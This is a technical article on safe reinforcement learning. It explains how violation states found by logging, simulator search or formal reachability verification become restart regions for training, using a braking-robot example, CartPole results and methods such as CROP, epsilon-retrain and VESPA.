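# Finding the states where a reinforcement learning agent breaks a safety constraint, and restarting its training from them

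## Constraints, violations and restart states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. An agent can do very well on average and still break a rule its designers care about. For example, a delivery robot may reach its goal almost every time but drive into a wall in a few situations. Restarting from violation regions is a training method that addresses this kind of failure. The training program records the situations in which the agent breaks the rule, groups similar ones into regions, and starts a share of the later practice runs inside those regions. Published tests cover simulated robots, a small power network and classic control problems such as balancing a pole on a cart.

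### States, actions and returns

A robot driving towards a wall at 2 m/s can brake at up to 2 m/s², and every 0.1 s it chooses how hard to brake. Each choice is one step. The state describes the situation at that step, which in this example is the distance to the wall and the speed, and the action is how hard the robot brakes. A policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each possible action. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's parameters.

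The robot covers 0.2 m per step at full speed. Stopping takes 2 ÷ 2 = 1 second, or ten steps, and requires 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 m. A robot at full speed less than 1 m from the wall will therefore hit it whatever its policy does next.

An episode is one run, from a first state until the task ends or a time limit stops it. After each step the environment, which in training is nearly always a simulator, gives the agent a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

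return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which depends partly on where episodes begin. The restart distribution is the probability distribution from which the first state of each training episode is drawn. Every environment has a default one, often uniform over some permitted range, and states drawn from this default are called ordinary starts. For the robot, an ordinary start might be any distance between 2 and 20 m from the wall, at any speed up to 2 m/s that leaves room to stop.

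### Two kinds of constraint

A safety constraint is a condition the agent must not break, such as "do not touch the wall", and a violation is a step at which the agent breaks it. The environment marks violations with a cost signal, a number that is positive at a violation and zero otherwise. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses several kinds of cost. Some are all-or-nothing and apply to a collision, a broken speed limit or a step outside the permitted area. Others increase with the severity of the violation, such as how deep a foot lands in a hazard zone. Finding the regions where violations occur requires knowing only whether the cost is positive.

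What the designer then demands of the cost can differ a good deal. A state-wise constraint must hold at every step of every episode. A cumulative constraint limits the total over an episode, and in the standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, it limits only the expected total:

maximise the expected return J(π), subject to expected total cost C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy and d is the limit. Tomilin and colleagues describe this as the most widely adopted approach in the field and set d at 25 per episode. With a cost of 1 per violating step, a policy could break the rule twenty times in every episode and still count as safe. Even a tight limit can allow violations, because the expected cost is an average over episodes. If the robot hits the wall once in 200 episodes, at a cost of 1 each time, its expected cost is 0.005, which satisfies a limit of 0.01 even though the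 robot has broken the state-wise rule.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) makes the same distinction and adds an intermediate type, the chance constraint, which requires the agent to stay in safe states for a whole run with at least a stated probability. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes a strict form of the cumulative constraint, which requires the total to stay under the limit with probability 1, so that good episodes cannot offset bad ones.

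Restarting from violation regions works on single steps, so it fits state-wise constraints most naturally. It can also be used under a cumulative limit, where the regions are where the agent accumulates cost.

### The algorithms underneath

The restart method changes only where episodes begin, not the learning algorithm. The experiments repeatedly use two algorithms that improve a policy by running it, estimating each action's advantage (how much better it turned out than the policy's average from that state), and making actions with a positive advantage more likely. Both risk changing the policy too much based on one batch of experience.

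*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, which limits the policy change directly. It maximises the estimated improvement subject to a cap on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a simpler method with a similar effect. PPO takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to move that ratio outside a band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a good action had probability 0.50, raising it past 0.60 would not improve the objective further. The band lets PPO train on the same batch several times. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this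 band and −0.39 with no limit.

PPO and TRPO are on-policy algorithms, which learn from episodes that the current policy has just produced and then discard them. They therefore cannot reuse an old collision directly as training data. Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploring Restart Distributions* that an on-policy agent can still create new experience near an old state if the simulator can return there.

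Neither algorithm has any notion of a constraint. The simplest remedy is to subtract the cost from the reward at a fixed rate, which leaves the designer to guess the rate. The Lagrangian method adjusts it during training. It maximises

J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ, never below zero, is the penalty weight. While the measured cost exceeds the limit, λ rises; while the cost is under the limit, λ falls, if need be to zero. With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 40 and a step size of 0.01, λ goes up by 0.15 at that update.

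Among the seven safe methods that Tomilin and colleagues compared, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier had the best safety record, keeping the cost under the limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty. It gave up reward to do this, and had the highest return of any safe policy in only two combinations. According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty also takes effect only after the mean cost has passed the limit, and it can lag behind the policy when cost estimates arrive late.

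When failures are rare, a batch may contain no violations. The measured cost is then zero and the multiplier λ drifts down, however badly the policy would behave in the situation that the batch missed. Restarts can be combined with the multiplier because they change how often the agent faces that situation, while the multiplier sets how heavily each violation counts. *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds restarts to PPO and TRPO, both with and without a multiplier.

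### Why ordinary starts give little practice at rare failures

Suppose the robot brakes too late in one episode out of 1,000, and each episode lasts 100 steps. Ten thousand episodes yield a million steps and ten collisions. In each collision, perhaps five steps involved a decision that could have prevented it, so about 50 of the million steps are relevant to the failure. In most of the others, the robot practices things it already does well.

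In policy gradient methods, the gradient of the expected return is a sum over states, with each state's term weighted by how often the current policy visits that state (with discounting). A state the policy rarely visits therefore contributes little, even if the policy's action there is terrible. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, call this insensitivity to improvement at unlikely states the fundamental problem with policy gradients. In their two-state example, the policy starts by spending 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other. As it learns to stay in the first, the share of its time spent in the second falls as low as one in ten million, and progress stalls on a long plateau. They were writing about reward, but safety constraints have the same problem, since each improvement in safety leaves the agent with less of the experience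 it needs to improve further.

Marzari and colleagues argue that an agent needs many collisions around the same state to learn to avoid them, but that a uniform restart distribution scatters the agent so widely that similar collisions seldom recur.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) shows how rare failures can be in a policy that looks finished. It examines decision-tree policies for CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, in which an episode fails if the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. One tree earned close to the maximum return, and when it was run from 10⁸ sampled start states, it failed within 200 steps from only 12 of them. That is one failure in about 8.3 million episodes, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have roughly one chance in 8,300 of containing any. Ordinary training would reach such a state only by chance, if at all. Most failures worth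 fixing are more common than this, and where violations are frequent, ordinary starts may produce plenty of them. The case for restarts is strongest once the agent rarely makes mistakes.

### The loop and what it needs

The published methods differ in their details, but the procedure has five steps.

1. Find states that lead to a violation. The cost signal marks violations as they happen in training. A search program or a formal verifier, which checks whole sets of states mathematically, can also look for counterexamples: states or regions from which the current policy breaks the constraint.
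2. Step back from the violation to an earlier state. The lookback is the number of steps between the two. The violating state itself is a poor place to begin, as König and colleagues note, because the damage is done. For the robot even one step back is too late: at 0.2 m from the wall and full speed, maximum braking still leaves it moving at about 1.8 m/s on impact.
3. Draw a violation region around the earlier state, usually a box with one interval per feature, and merge it with any similar region already in the collection. A region for the robot might hold distances from 1.2 to 1.3 m and speeds from 1.9 to 2.0 m/s.
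4. Restart. With a chosen mixing probability, the next episode begins in a violation region; otherwise it begins at an ordinary start.
5. Check whether the new policy still fails in the regions, by sampling states from them or by formal verification, and go round again.

Methods differ in how often they find violations and restart training from them. In ε-retrain, Marzari and colleagues add to the collection of restart states at each violation and, after every episode, choose where the next one starts. König and colleagues verify a policy that has finished training, fine-tune it from the regions that failed and verify it again, for at most 11 rounds on CartPole.

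The method requires a cost signal, so the designer must be able to write a test that separates violating steps from acceptable ones. Without such a test, the method cannot identify which states to collect. The test is rarely hard to write for collisions or speed limits, and Marzari and colleagues regard cost signals as standard in safe reinforcement learning.

The second requirement, a simulator that can be reset to chosen states, is more demanding. Kakade and Langford describe the ability to restart as much weaker than full knowledge of how the environment behaves, but much stronger than "irreversible" experience, in which the agent follows a single trajectory and can never go back. A physical robot is mostly limited to irreversible experience. Resetting the simulator also requires a complete state, which the agent's observations may not provide. For example, a few laser distance readings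 do not determine where in a building the robot is, which is why Tavakoli and colleagues store the simulator's true states alongside the agent's experience. Their agents need the reset only in training. They are evaluated from ordinary start states, and the finished policy can run where no reset is available.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers first used restart distributions in reinforcement learning theory to address poor exploration. In 2002, Kakade and Langford proposed training the agent from a more uniform distribution of starting states than the task supplies, so that unlikely states would count in the objective. They also recognized that when the class of available policies is limited, the best policy for the altered starting states may perform badly from the task's usual ones.

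Later methods aimed to increase returns by restarting the agent from useful states in its own experience. The "vine" variant of TRPO resets the simulator to states the policy has just visited and tries several actions from each, which gives less noisy estimates of the actions' values. Tavakoli and colleagues stored past states and started some episodes from them, with versions that favoured surprising states or states from high-scoring episodes.

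The regions came from research on safety. Engineers had been writing safety properties by hand, typically three to five per project, each pairing a box of states with an action that the policy must not choose there. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) automated this with a procedure called CROP. Whenever the agent receives a cost signal, CROP draws a small box around the preceding state, records the action taken there, and merges boxes for similar accidents. It uses the boxes to compute a reward penalty and discards them at the start of each episode, but never restarts the agent inside them.

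ε-retrain, from an overlapping group of researchers, took that further step in 2024. It keeps its regions, under the name "retrain areas", from one episode to the next and starts new episodes in them. VESPA followed in November 2026 and takes its regions from a formal verifier, which can find failures that no training episode has reached. In exchange it needs a mathematical model of the environment's dynamics, and König and colleagues have so far applied it only to decision-tree policies on two small control tasks.

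## Finding states that lead to a violation

Every violation region begins with a state from which the agent broke, or could break, the safety constraint. These states can come from the training log, a search in a simulator, or a formal verifier. Formal verification is the most thorough method, but it works only on small problems. The other two need less computation but can miss rare failures.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | What finding nothing shows |
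|---|---|---|---|
| Logging the cost signal | Almost none, since training produces the data anyway | States the agent visits in training | Violations were rare on the paths the agent took |
| Searching in a simulator | Extra episodes, from thousands to many millions | Any start state the simulator can be set to | This search failed, and a rarer failure may remain |
| Proof by reachability | A model of the dynamics, and memory that can grow very fast with the horizon | Every state reachable from the chosen start states | The policy is safe for that model, those start states and that number of steps |

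A method of finding counterexamples is sound if every counterexample it returns is real, meaning that the policy does break the constraint from that state. It is complete if it always returns a counterexample when one exists. Finding no counterexample proves the policy safe only if the method is complete. A search that runs the policy in an accurate simulator is sound, because anyone can replay the failing episode, but it is not complete. A reachability verifier is usually complete up to its horizon but not sound. Verification researchers use the two terms the other way round, and call a verifier sound when its "safe" verdicts are always right.

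### Logging violations during training

Logging the state before each violation, as CROP and ε-retrain do, takes one comparison per step and a little storage. Marzari and colleagues ruled out formal verification inside CROP's training loop because verifying a neural network is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm is fast on every case.

The log also captures failures that nobody specified by hand. The CROP experiments compared the logged properties with five handwritten ones in a navigation task with fixed obstacles. The number of handwritten properties that matched the robot's accidents stayed constant during training. The number of matching logged properties was much higher and tended to rise towards the end, which the researchers attribute to the agent finding borderline cases.

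In CROP's environments a collision does not end the episode, so a robot that stays pressed against an obstacle for 30 steps produces 30 positive costs. For 29 of them, the preceding state is already a collision and is useless as a place to restart. Logging a positive cost only when the previous step had none avoids this problem.

Entries also go out of date. During training the agent picks some actions at random to explore, so a logged collision may come from an unlucky action that the finished policy would hardly ever choose. The policy also changes as it trains. Marzari and colleagues mapped where ε-retrain had collected its regions in the first and last training epochs of a navigation task, and found them spread more evenly over the environment at the end. An old entry shows that an earlier version of the policy failed there, so checking whether the current version does too requires a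 new run.

A log cannot contain a state the agent never visits. When the log stops growing, the agent may have become safe, or its remaining failures may have become too rare to appear.

### How rare a failure can be

The CartPole tree that failed from 12 of 10⁸ sampled start states shows how large this gap can be. Its estimated failure probability is p = 12 ÷ 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per episode. The chance that N independent test episodes include at least one failure is

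1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

which is close to Np when Np is small. For 1,000 episodes this is the 1 in 8,000 or so given earlier. Even a million episodes would reveal the failure with a chance of only 11%, and a 95% chance takes about 25 million. The estimate of p is itself uncertain because it rests on only 12 events, but the true rate very probably lies between one in 5 million and one in 16 million.

A test without failures is weak evidence that failures are extremely rare. If 1,000 episodes contain no failure, the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, which is 25,000 times this tree's actual rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Training is also unlikely to expose the problem. König and colleagues pretrained their own CartPole trees for 50 million steps, enough for 100,000 full-length episodes of 500 steps. At this tree's failure rate, that many episodes would contain 0.012 failures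 on average.

The failing states could be ordinary ones that lie close together. A CartPole start state has four features: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. If the failing starts formed a single region with the same relative width in every feature, it would cover nearly 2% of each feature's range, since 0.0186⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With more features, a region of the same relative width would make up an even smaller share of the start states.

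The tree was one of 21 that König and colleagues extracted from a trained neural network. They could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and they found failing episodes for all but one among 10⁸ sampled starts. Brute-force sampling is evidently feasible on CartPole, which takes little compute to simulate, but it would be much harder with a detailed robot simulator.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

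Falsification is a search for an episode that breaks a stated rule. It usually scores each episode by how close it came to a violation. For the braking robot, the score could be the smallest distance to the wall during the episode. The search program runs episodes from some start states, then concentrates on states similar to those whose episodes came closest to a collision.

Standard optimisation methods can direct the search. The cross-entropy method samples a batch of start states, keeps the worst few per cent, fits a new sampling distribution to them and repeats. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of the score to past runs and uses it to choose the next one, which suits slow simulators. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, used Bayesian optimisation to find counterexamples and then refined the trained policy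 against them. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) adds the scenarios it finds to the agent's training set, which is close to restarting from violation regions. The paper expresses its rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language that can include timing, such as "after the alarm, stop within five seconds".

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) analyses the search for rare failures as importance sampling, which means drawing samples from a distribution altered to favour high scores. This makes failures more likely to turn up exactly when they score higher than other episodes. That is easy to arrange for the braking robot, because near misses lie next to collisions. It can be harder for a decision tree, because its action changes abruptly at each threshold. A small region of failures may then be surrounded by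 episodes that look safe, and the score does not help the search find it.

Fuzzing comes from software testing and relies less on one score. A fuzzer makes small changes to earlier test cases, called seeds, then runs the changed cases and keeps those that look promising. *CureFuzz*, which *Learning from the Test* (2026) uses for its safety tests, selects seeds by several criteria and favours unfamiliar situations, so that it finds many kinds of crash instead of the same one repeatedly. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) compared five fuzzing methods and random testing on three tasks, including MountainCar, in which a car must build up momentum to leave a valley, and the driving simulator CARLA. They recommend combining complementary methods. They also found that the crashes could be used to make the agent more robust and to train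 a monitor to warn of danger.

*Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, directly compares searching for violations with formal verification, which can catch those a search misses. The policies are ensembles of decision trees for planning and control tasks, such as driving a truck along an icy road. A fuzzer runs the policy from up to 10,000 start states, with chance events biased towards failure. A second program finds the faults in each unsafe run, meaning the decisions that led from a state where safety was still possible to one where it was not. It then changes the trees so that the policy takes different actions in those states, and the process repeats. When the fuzzer finds nothing new, a formal verifier can check the policy.

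In all but one of the benchmarks with a result, leaving out the verifier did not change the measured safety of the final policies. The exception was a truck task on icy roads, where the policy repaired with fuzzing alone was still unsafe from 29.3% of the test start states, and adding the verifier reduced this to zero. On the benchmarks where it finished, finding and analysing the faults took about an hour at most, whereas the verifier often reached its 12-hour limit.

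This is a good argument for fuzzing first, but it does not cover very rare failures. Between 1.1% and 100% of the test start states led to a violation under the original policies, so failures were easy to find. The final scores also come from at most 10,000 start states per benchmark, too few to expose a failure as rare as the CartPole tree's. Cascioli and colleagues point out that a policy can score 0% unsafe on this test and still be unsafe. They prove that, given unlimited time on a finite problem, their fuzzing loop eventually finds and fixes every fault. They cannot tell from a finite run whether every fault has been fixed, so they still need the verifier to certify a policy.

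### Safety critics and counterexample-guided repair

Running an episode to its end from every candidate state takes a lot of computation. A safety critic avoids this by learning to estimate, from a state or from a state and an action, whether a violation lies ahead. Checking the constraint only shows whether the current state violates it. A robot 0.9 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s satisfies "do not touch the wall", although it can no longer stop in time. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the states that satisfy the constraint now from those where the current policy will keep satisfying it.

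Critics differ in what they predict. The critic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) outputs a number whose sign and size indicate whether the system should stay safe over the next H steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) estimates the probability that a multi-step action, such as driving to the next junction, will lead to a violation. On a map where the agent had to avoid a military zone and, at certain hours, the roads around a school, this critic correctly identified the high-risk moves. When the critic learned during the agent's training, the agent had 87% and 83% fewer total violations than two comparison methods without the critic. A critic trained beforehand brought violations close to zero.

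Both systems use the critic to block or correct dangerous actions. To choose restart states, a program could use the critic to rank many candidates much faster than simulation could, then simulate only those rated most dangerous. The simulation matters because the critic can be wrong. It can rate a harmless state as dangerous, and it has little basis for judging states unlike those in its training data, so it can miss some of the same dangerous states that the log misses.

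*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) describes a repair procedure built around a safety critic. The procedure starts from a trained agent that may be unsafe, to avoid training a new one.

1. Search for counterexamples.
2. Add them to the set found so far.
3. Adjust the agent so that the critic rates its behaviour as safe on the whole set. The critic makes this possible because it is differentiable, so its gradient shows how to change the agent's parameters, which a simulator often cannot do.
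4. Repair the critic together with the agent. Otherwise the agent could satisfy a critic that is simply wrong about those states.
5. Search again, and stop when no counterexample turns up.

The paper has no experiments, and the procedure is not guaranteed to stop. Changing a neural network to fix its behaviour in one state can break its behaviour in another, so new counterexamples may keep appearing. If the loop does stop, this proves the agent safe only if the method used in step 1 is complete, because an incomplete method can miss violations.

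*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) trains a controller together with a certificate, a function that proves the system stays safe, and checks both with Marabou, a sound and complete neural network verifier. After each counterexample, the method adds several nearby points to the training data so that the network learns to behave well around the counterexample instead of memorising one point. When Marabou finds no more counterexamples, the controller is proven safe.

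### One step of VESPA's verifier

Reachability analysis computes all the states a system could be in one step after any permitted start state, then after two steps, and so on, and checks whether any of them is unsafe. VESPA applies this to policies that are single decision trees. Each internal node of such a tree tests whether a feature is below a threshold, and each leaf holds one action. Each leaf therefore covers a box of states that all get the same action.

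König and colleagues represent the reachable states after step i as a collection Sᵢ of boxes. For a tree with L leaves, where leaf j covers the region Rⱼ and has the action aⱼ, the next collection is

Sᵢ₊₁ = Reduce( { f̂(b ∩ Rⱼ, aⱼ) : b in Sᵢ, j = 1, …, L } )

Here b ∩ Rⱼ is the part of box b that falls under leaf j, and empty parts are omitted. The function f̂ is a slightly pessimistic version of the environment's dynamics.

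For example, suppose the braking robot's tree has one question, whether the wall is less than 1.19 m away. If it is, the robot brakes fully at 2 m/s²; otherwise it does not brake. In one step of 0.1 s, coasting shortens the distance by 0.1 times the speed. Full braking shortens it by 0.01 m less and lowers the speed by 0.2 m/s. Suppose the verifier now holds a box with distances from 1.10 to 1.20 m and speeds from 1.8 to 2.0 m/s.

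1. Split the box by the leaves. The threshold at 1.19 m cuts it in two. The near piece, from 1.10 to 1.19 m, brakes, and the far piece, from 1.19 to 1.20 m, coasts. Because the tree's thresholds run parallel to the sides of the box, this cut is exact.
2. Apply the dynamics with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. For the far piece, the smallest new distance combines the smallest old distance with the highest speed, 1.19 − 0.20 = 0.99 m. The largest is 1.20 − 0.18 = 1.02 m, and the speeds stay at 1.8 to 2.0 m/s. The near piece becomes a box from 0.91 to 1.02 m and from 1.6 to 1.8 m/s.
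3. Drop duplicates, and drop any box that lies inside another box with the same action. A box from 0.95 to 1.00 m and 1.65 to 1.75 m/s that had also come from full braking would go, because the braking box above already contains it. This loses nothing: any state reachable from the smaller box is also reachable from the larger one.
4. Intersect each box with the unsafe set. For the robot this is every distance of zero or less. Neither box touches it, so both go on to the next step.

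On CartPole, a state is unsafe if the cart is more than 2.4 units from the centre or the pole is more than 0.2094 radians (12 degrees) from upright. If a box contains any unsafe states, the verifier returns "unsafe" along with that part of the box and the actions that led there. VESPA uses these to trace back to an earlier region from which to restart training. If no box contains an unsafe state within the chosen number of steps, the verifier returns "safe".

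### Why "safe" is a proof and "unsafe" may be a false alarm

Because f̂ is pessimistic, each computed box contains every state the system could really reach, and usually a few that it could not. König and colleagues also round every number outwards so that rounding errors cannot make a box too small. If none of the boxes touches the unsafe set, no real episode can reach it.

An overlap proves much less, because the overlapping part may consist of states that no episode reaches. For example, the new box for the robot's far piece includes the state 0.99 m from the wall at 2.0 m/s, from which the robot will crash because it needs 1 m to stop. About ten steps later, the verifier would find an overlap with the wall and return "unsafe".

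But suppose the original start states had distances from 1.30 to 1.38 m and speeds from 1.8 to 2.0 m/s. After one step of coasting, a robot at 2.0 m/s is at most 1.18 m from the wall, so it brakes immediately and stops in time. Only robots at 1.9 m/s or less can still be 1.19 m away, and those coast for one more step. They then have at least 1.00 m left and need about 0.90 m to stop. The policy is safe from every one of these starts. The false alarm arises because a box stores a range for distance and a range for speed but does not record which distances go with which speeds.

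VESPA can also use zonotopes, symmetrical shapes whose sides may slant, which lets them preserve the connection between variables. They follow linear dynamics exactly, but unlike boxes, they can't be cut exactly at a leaf boundary. König and colleagues use boxes for CartPole, where the policy switches actions often, and zonotopes for MountainCar, where position and speed are closely linked.

They also measured how far the boxes extend beyond the true range of states. For a sample of 18,581 CartPole boxes, the median excess per step was at most 0.02% of the width of the true range in any feature. The excess matters more over many steps, because a box that extends slightly past a leaf boundary produces an extra piece with a different action, as the robot's did. They also divided the start states behind a first violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every smaller box got past the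 step at which the large one had failed. The violation at that step was therefore an artefact of the large box's excess, although the policy might still have failed later.

On MountainCar, where the requirement is to reach the goal within 200 steps, false alarms were rare. Of 2,737 start regions without a proof, 2,698 (98.6%) contained an actual episode that missed the goal.

False alarms do limited harm when they are used only to choose training states, because the agent just practises where it did not need to. König and colleagues argue that their false alarms do not impair training, since starting from the counterexample regions clearly helped. Outside reinforcement learning, Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, also accept false alarms. Their verifier may reject a valid safety certificate but never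 accepts an invalid one, and they can make the check finer in the next round. With VESPA, running the policy from a few hundred states in a flagged region can confirm a failure with little compute, though finding no failure does not rule out a rare one.

### Why memory limits the horizon

Splitting makes the method exact at leaf boundaries, but it takes a lot of computation because the number of boxes can grow exponentially. The trees in VESPA have a depth of 7 and so up to 2⁷ = 128 leaves. In the worst case, one box becomes 128 boxes after one step and 16,384 after two. Real boxes are small and cross few boundaries, but even if a boundary cut each box in two only once every five steps, one box would become 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, after 200 steps. Dropping boxes contained in others slows this growth but does not stop it.

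On CartPole, 40 of the 48 VESPA runs ended with the verifier out of memory, and none produced a proof for the full 200 steps. The steps checked up to that point are still proven safe. But if the verifier runs out of memory before finding an overlap, it provides neither a full proof nor any new states to restart from, so the loop has to end.

A check over a short horizon can miss failures that happen later. All six CartPole policies that König and colleagues examined closely had near-maximum returns and passed a check over 10 steps, the horizon used in an earlier study of tree policies. At least two of them fail before step 200.

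VESPA never merges neighbouring boxes into a larger one that encloses them. Merging would save memory, but the larger box would contain more unreachable states and cause more false alarms. Dividing the start states into many small regions and verifying each separately makes the boxes tighter. For MountainCar, which has only two features, König and colleagues used 16,384 start regions, and a typical verification over the full 200 steps took 23 seconds. The typical CartPole verification took 180 seconds.

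### Abstract states and proofs without a step limit

Trainify, a system from 2022, makes verification easier by simplifying the policy's input. It divides the state space into a finite number of cells, called abstract states, and trains a neural network that receives only the cell, so the policy chooses the same action for every state in a cell. If verification fails, Trainify divides the cells further where the violation occurred, which lets the policy make finer distinctions there. According to König and colleagues, it then trains the network again from scratch, which takes a lot of computation. Trainify uses the counterexamples only to choose which cells to divide and does not start training episodes from them. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a rival system, reports needing fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks, though it predicts that Trainify's verification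 would be faster.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, also use policies with one action per cell, but they repair the policy without retraining. Their program, ReachECO, can be seen as a successor to the repair loop of Boetius and Leue, with a reachability verifier in place of the critic. When a box fails, the program looks for a different action that keeps it safe. If there is none, it goes back a step and looks for a safe sequence of actions one step longer. It then looks for a single policy that satisfies all the repairs found so far, changing only the cells that those repairs involve. Unlike the 2024 procedure, it provably stops, either with a certified policy or with the answer "unknown".

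It can also prove safety with no step limit. If the states reachable after a step all lie within those reachable before it, later steps cannot reach new states, so a policy that has been safe up to that point stays safe. Kresse and colleagues obtained such proofs for all five of their cruise-control policies. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) had earlier obtained a similar kind of proof with a different method. For its proof, it replaced the neural network with a simple program and searched for a set of safe states that the program never leaves. The proof covers the program, which then overrides the network whenever the network is about to leave that set.

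In a ReachECO test that resembles the CartPole example, a controller for a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test episodes, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the test episodes had almost never visited. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the violation was real but rare, or appeared only because the verifier's boxes were too large.

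These proofs still cover only small systems with known dynamics, such as CartPole, which has four features, and MountainCar, which has two. The navigation robot in the ε-retrain experiments has 22 features, and most of them are laser readings that depend on obstacles the robot has no map of. For a robot like that, the practical ways to find restart states are to take them from the training log and to search for them in the simulator.

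## Choosing how far before the violation to restart

The log or the verifier shows where the agent broke the safety constraint, but a restart is useful only from a state where the agent could still have avoided the violation. The lookback is how far before the violation the restart begins. If it is too short, the agent practises in states where no action can prevent the violation, and if it is too long, the agent mostly practises things it already does well.

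### States that are already lost

An unrecoverable state is one that satisfies the constraint but from which every sequence of actions ends in a violation. Suppose the braking robot coasts into the wall at 2 m/s. The table shows what would have happened if it had braked fully from each earlier step.

| Steps before impact | Distance from the wall | Result of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 m | Hits the wall at 1.8 m/s |
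| 2 | 0.4 m | Hits the wall at 1.5 m/s |
| 3 | 0.6 m | Hits the wall at 1.3 m/s |
| 4 | 0.8 m | Hits the wall at 0.9 m/s |
| 5 | 1.0 m | Comes to rest just as it reaches the wall |
| 6 | 1.2 m | Stops 0.2 m short |

Five steps before impact is the last point at which the robot could brake in time, and it leaves no margin. The simulator may also record the first violation slightly past the wall. If it is recorded 0.1 m past, the state five steps earlier is only 0.9 m from the wall, too close for the robot to stop. Six steps is the shortest lookback that always leaves enough room.

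PPO and TRPO learn from differences between actions. In a lost state every action leads to the same collision, so all the advantages are close to zero and the agent learns almost nothing about avoiding it. A cost that rises with severity gives the agent a little to learn from, because braking from 0.6 m reduces the impact speed from 2.0 to 1.3 m/s.

A state from which the current policy always fails may still be recoverable by a better policy. Those are the states worth restarting from.

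The right lookback depends on speed. With maximum deceleration a and steps of length Δt, a robot coasting at speed v needs v²/2a to stop and covers vΔt per step, so the last recoverable state is about

v ÷ (2aΔt)

steps before impact. This gives 5 steps at 2 m/s and 2.5 at 1 m/s.

The right lookback also depends on the policy. A robot that brakes fully from 0.99 m touches the wall nine steps later, so its last recoverable state is ten steps before the violation. A lookback of six steps suits an early policy that does not brake at all, but it is too short for a later policy that brakes slightly too late.

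*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) assumes that once the agent enters an unrecoverable state, the violation follows within H* steps, whatever the agent does. If so, a lookback of H* + 1 steps is always long enough. For the robot, H* is 10, the number of steps it takes to stop from full speed, so 11 steps are always enough.

### Going back a single step

CROP and ε-retrain both use the state immediately before the violation. This suits CROP because its rules forbid the action the agent took there. ε-retrain restarts the agent from that state, which also requires that the agent still have a good option there.

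Restarting one step before the violation is enough when the agent can change course immediately. The navigation robot in the CROP experiments chooses directly among six movements, including standing still. Marzari and colleagues describe how engineers wrote safety rules by hand, using the robot's top speed to calculate the smallest safe distance to an obstacle. Taking the preceding state from the log avoids that calculation but does not guarantee that the robot had room to stop.

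Checking only the next step for a violation is unreliable when the agent has momentum. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) labels an action unsafe if it could cause a violation on the very next step. This suits the grid worlds in the paper's experiments, where nothing has momentum. For the braking robot at full speed, 0.4 m from the wall, no action would count as unsafe under this test. At 0.2 m, full braking would still count as safe, even though it leaves the robot 0.01 m from the wall and moving at 1.8 m/s.

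### Tracing a region backwards

VESPA goes back several steps. It takes the part of a box that overlaps the unsafe set and applies the dynamics in reverse, once for each action the verifier recorded, starting with the most recent.

Suppose the robot coasted throughout, and the overlapping part runs from the wall to 0.1 m past it, with speeds from 1.8 to 2.0 m/s. With interval arithmetic, each reverse step moves the near edge of the box back by 0.18 m and the far edge by 0.20 m.

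- Four steps back, the box covers distances from 0.62 to 0.80 m. All of it is lost, since even a robot at 1.8 m/s needs 0.81 m to stop.
- Five steps back, it covers 0.80 to 1.00 m, and about half of it is lost.
- Six steps back, it covers 0.98 to 1.20 m, and less than 1% of it is lost.

VESPA draws start states uniformly from each box, so in this example one extra step makes the difference between wasting half of the restarts and wasting almost none.

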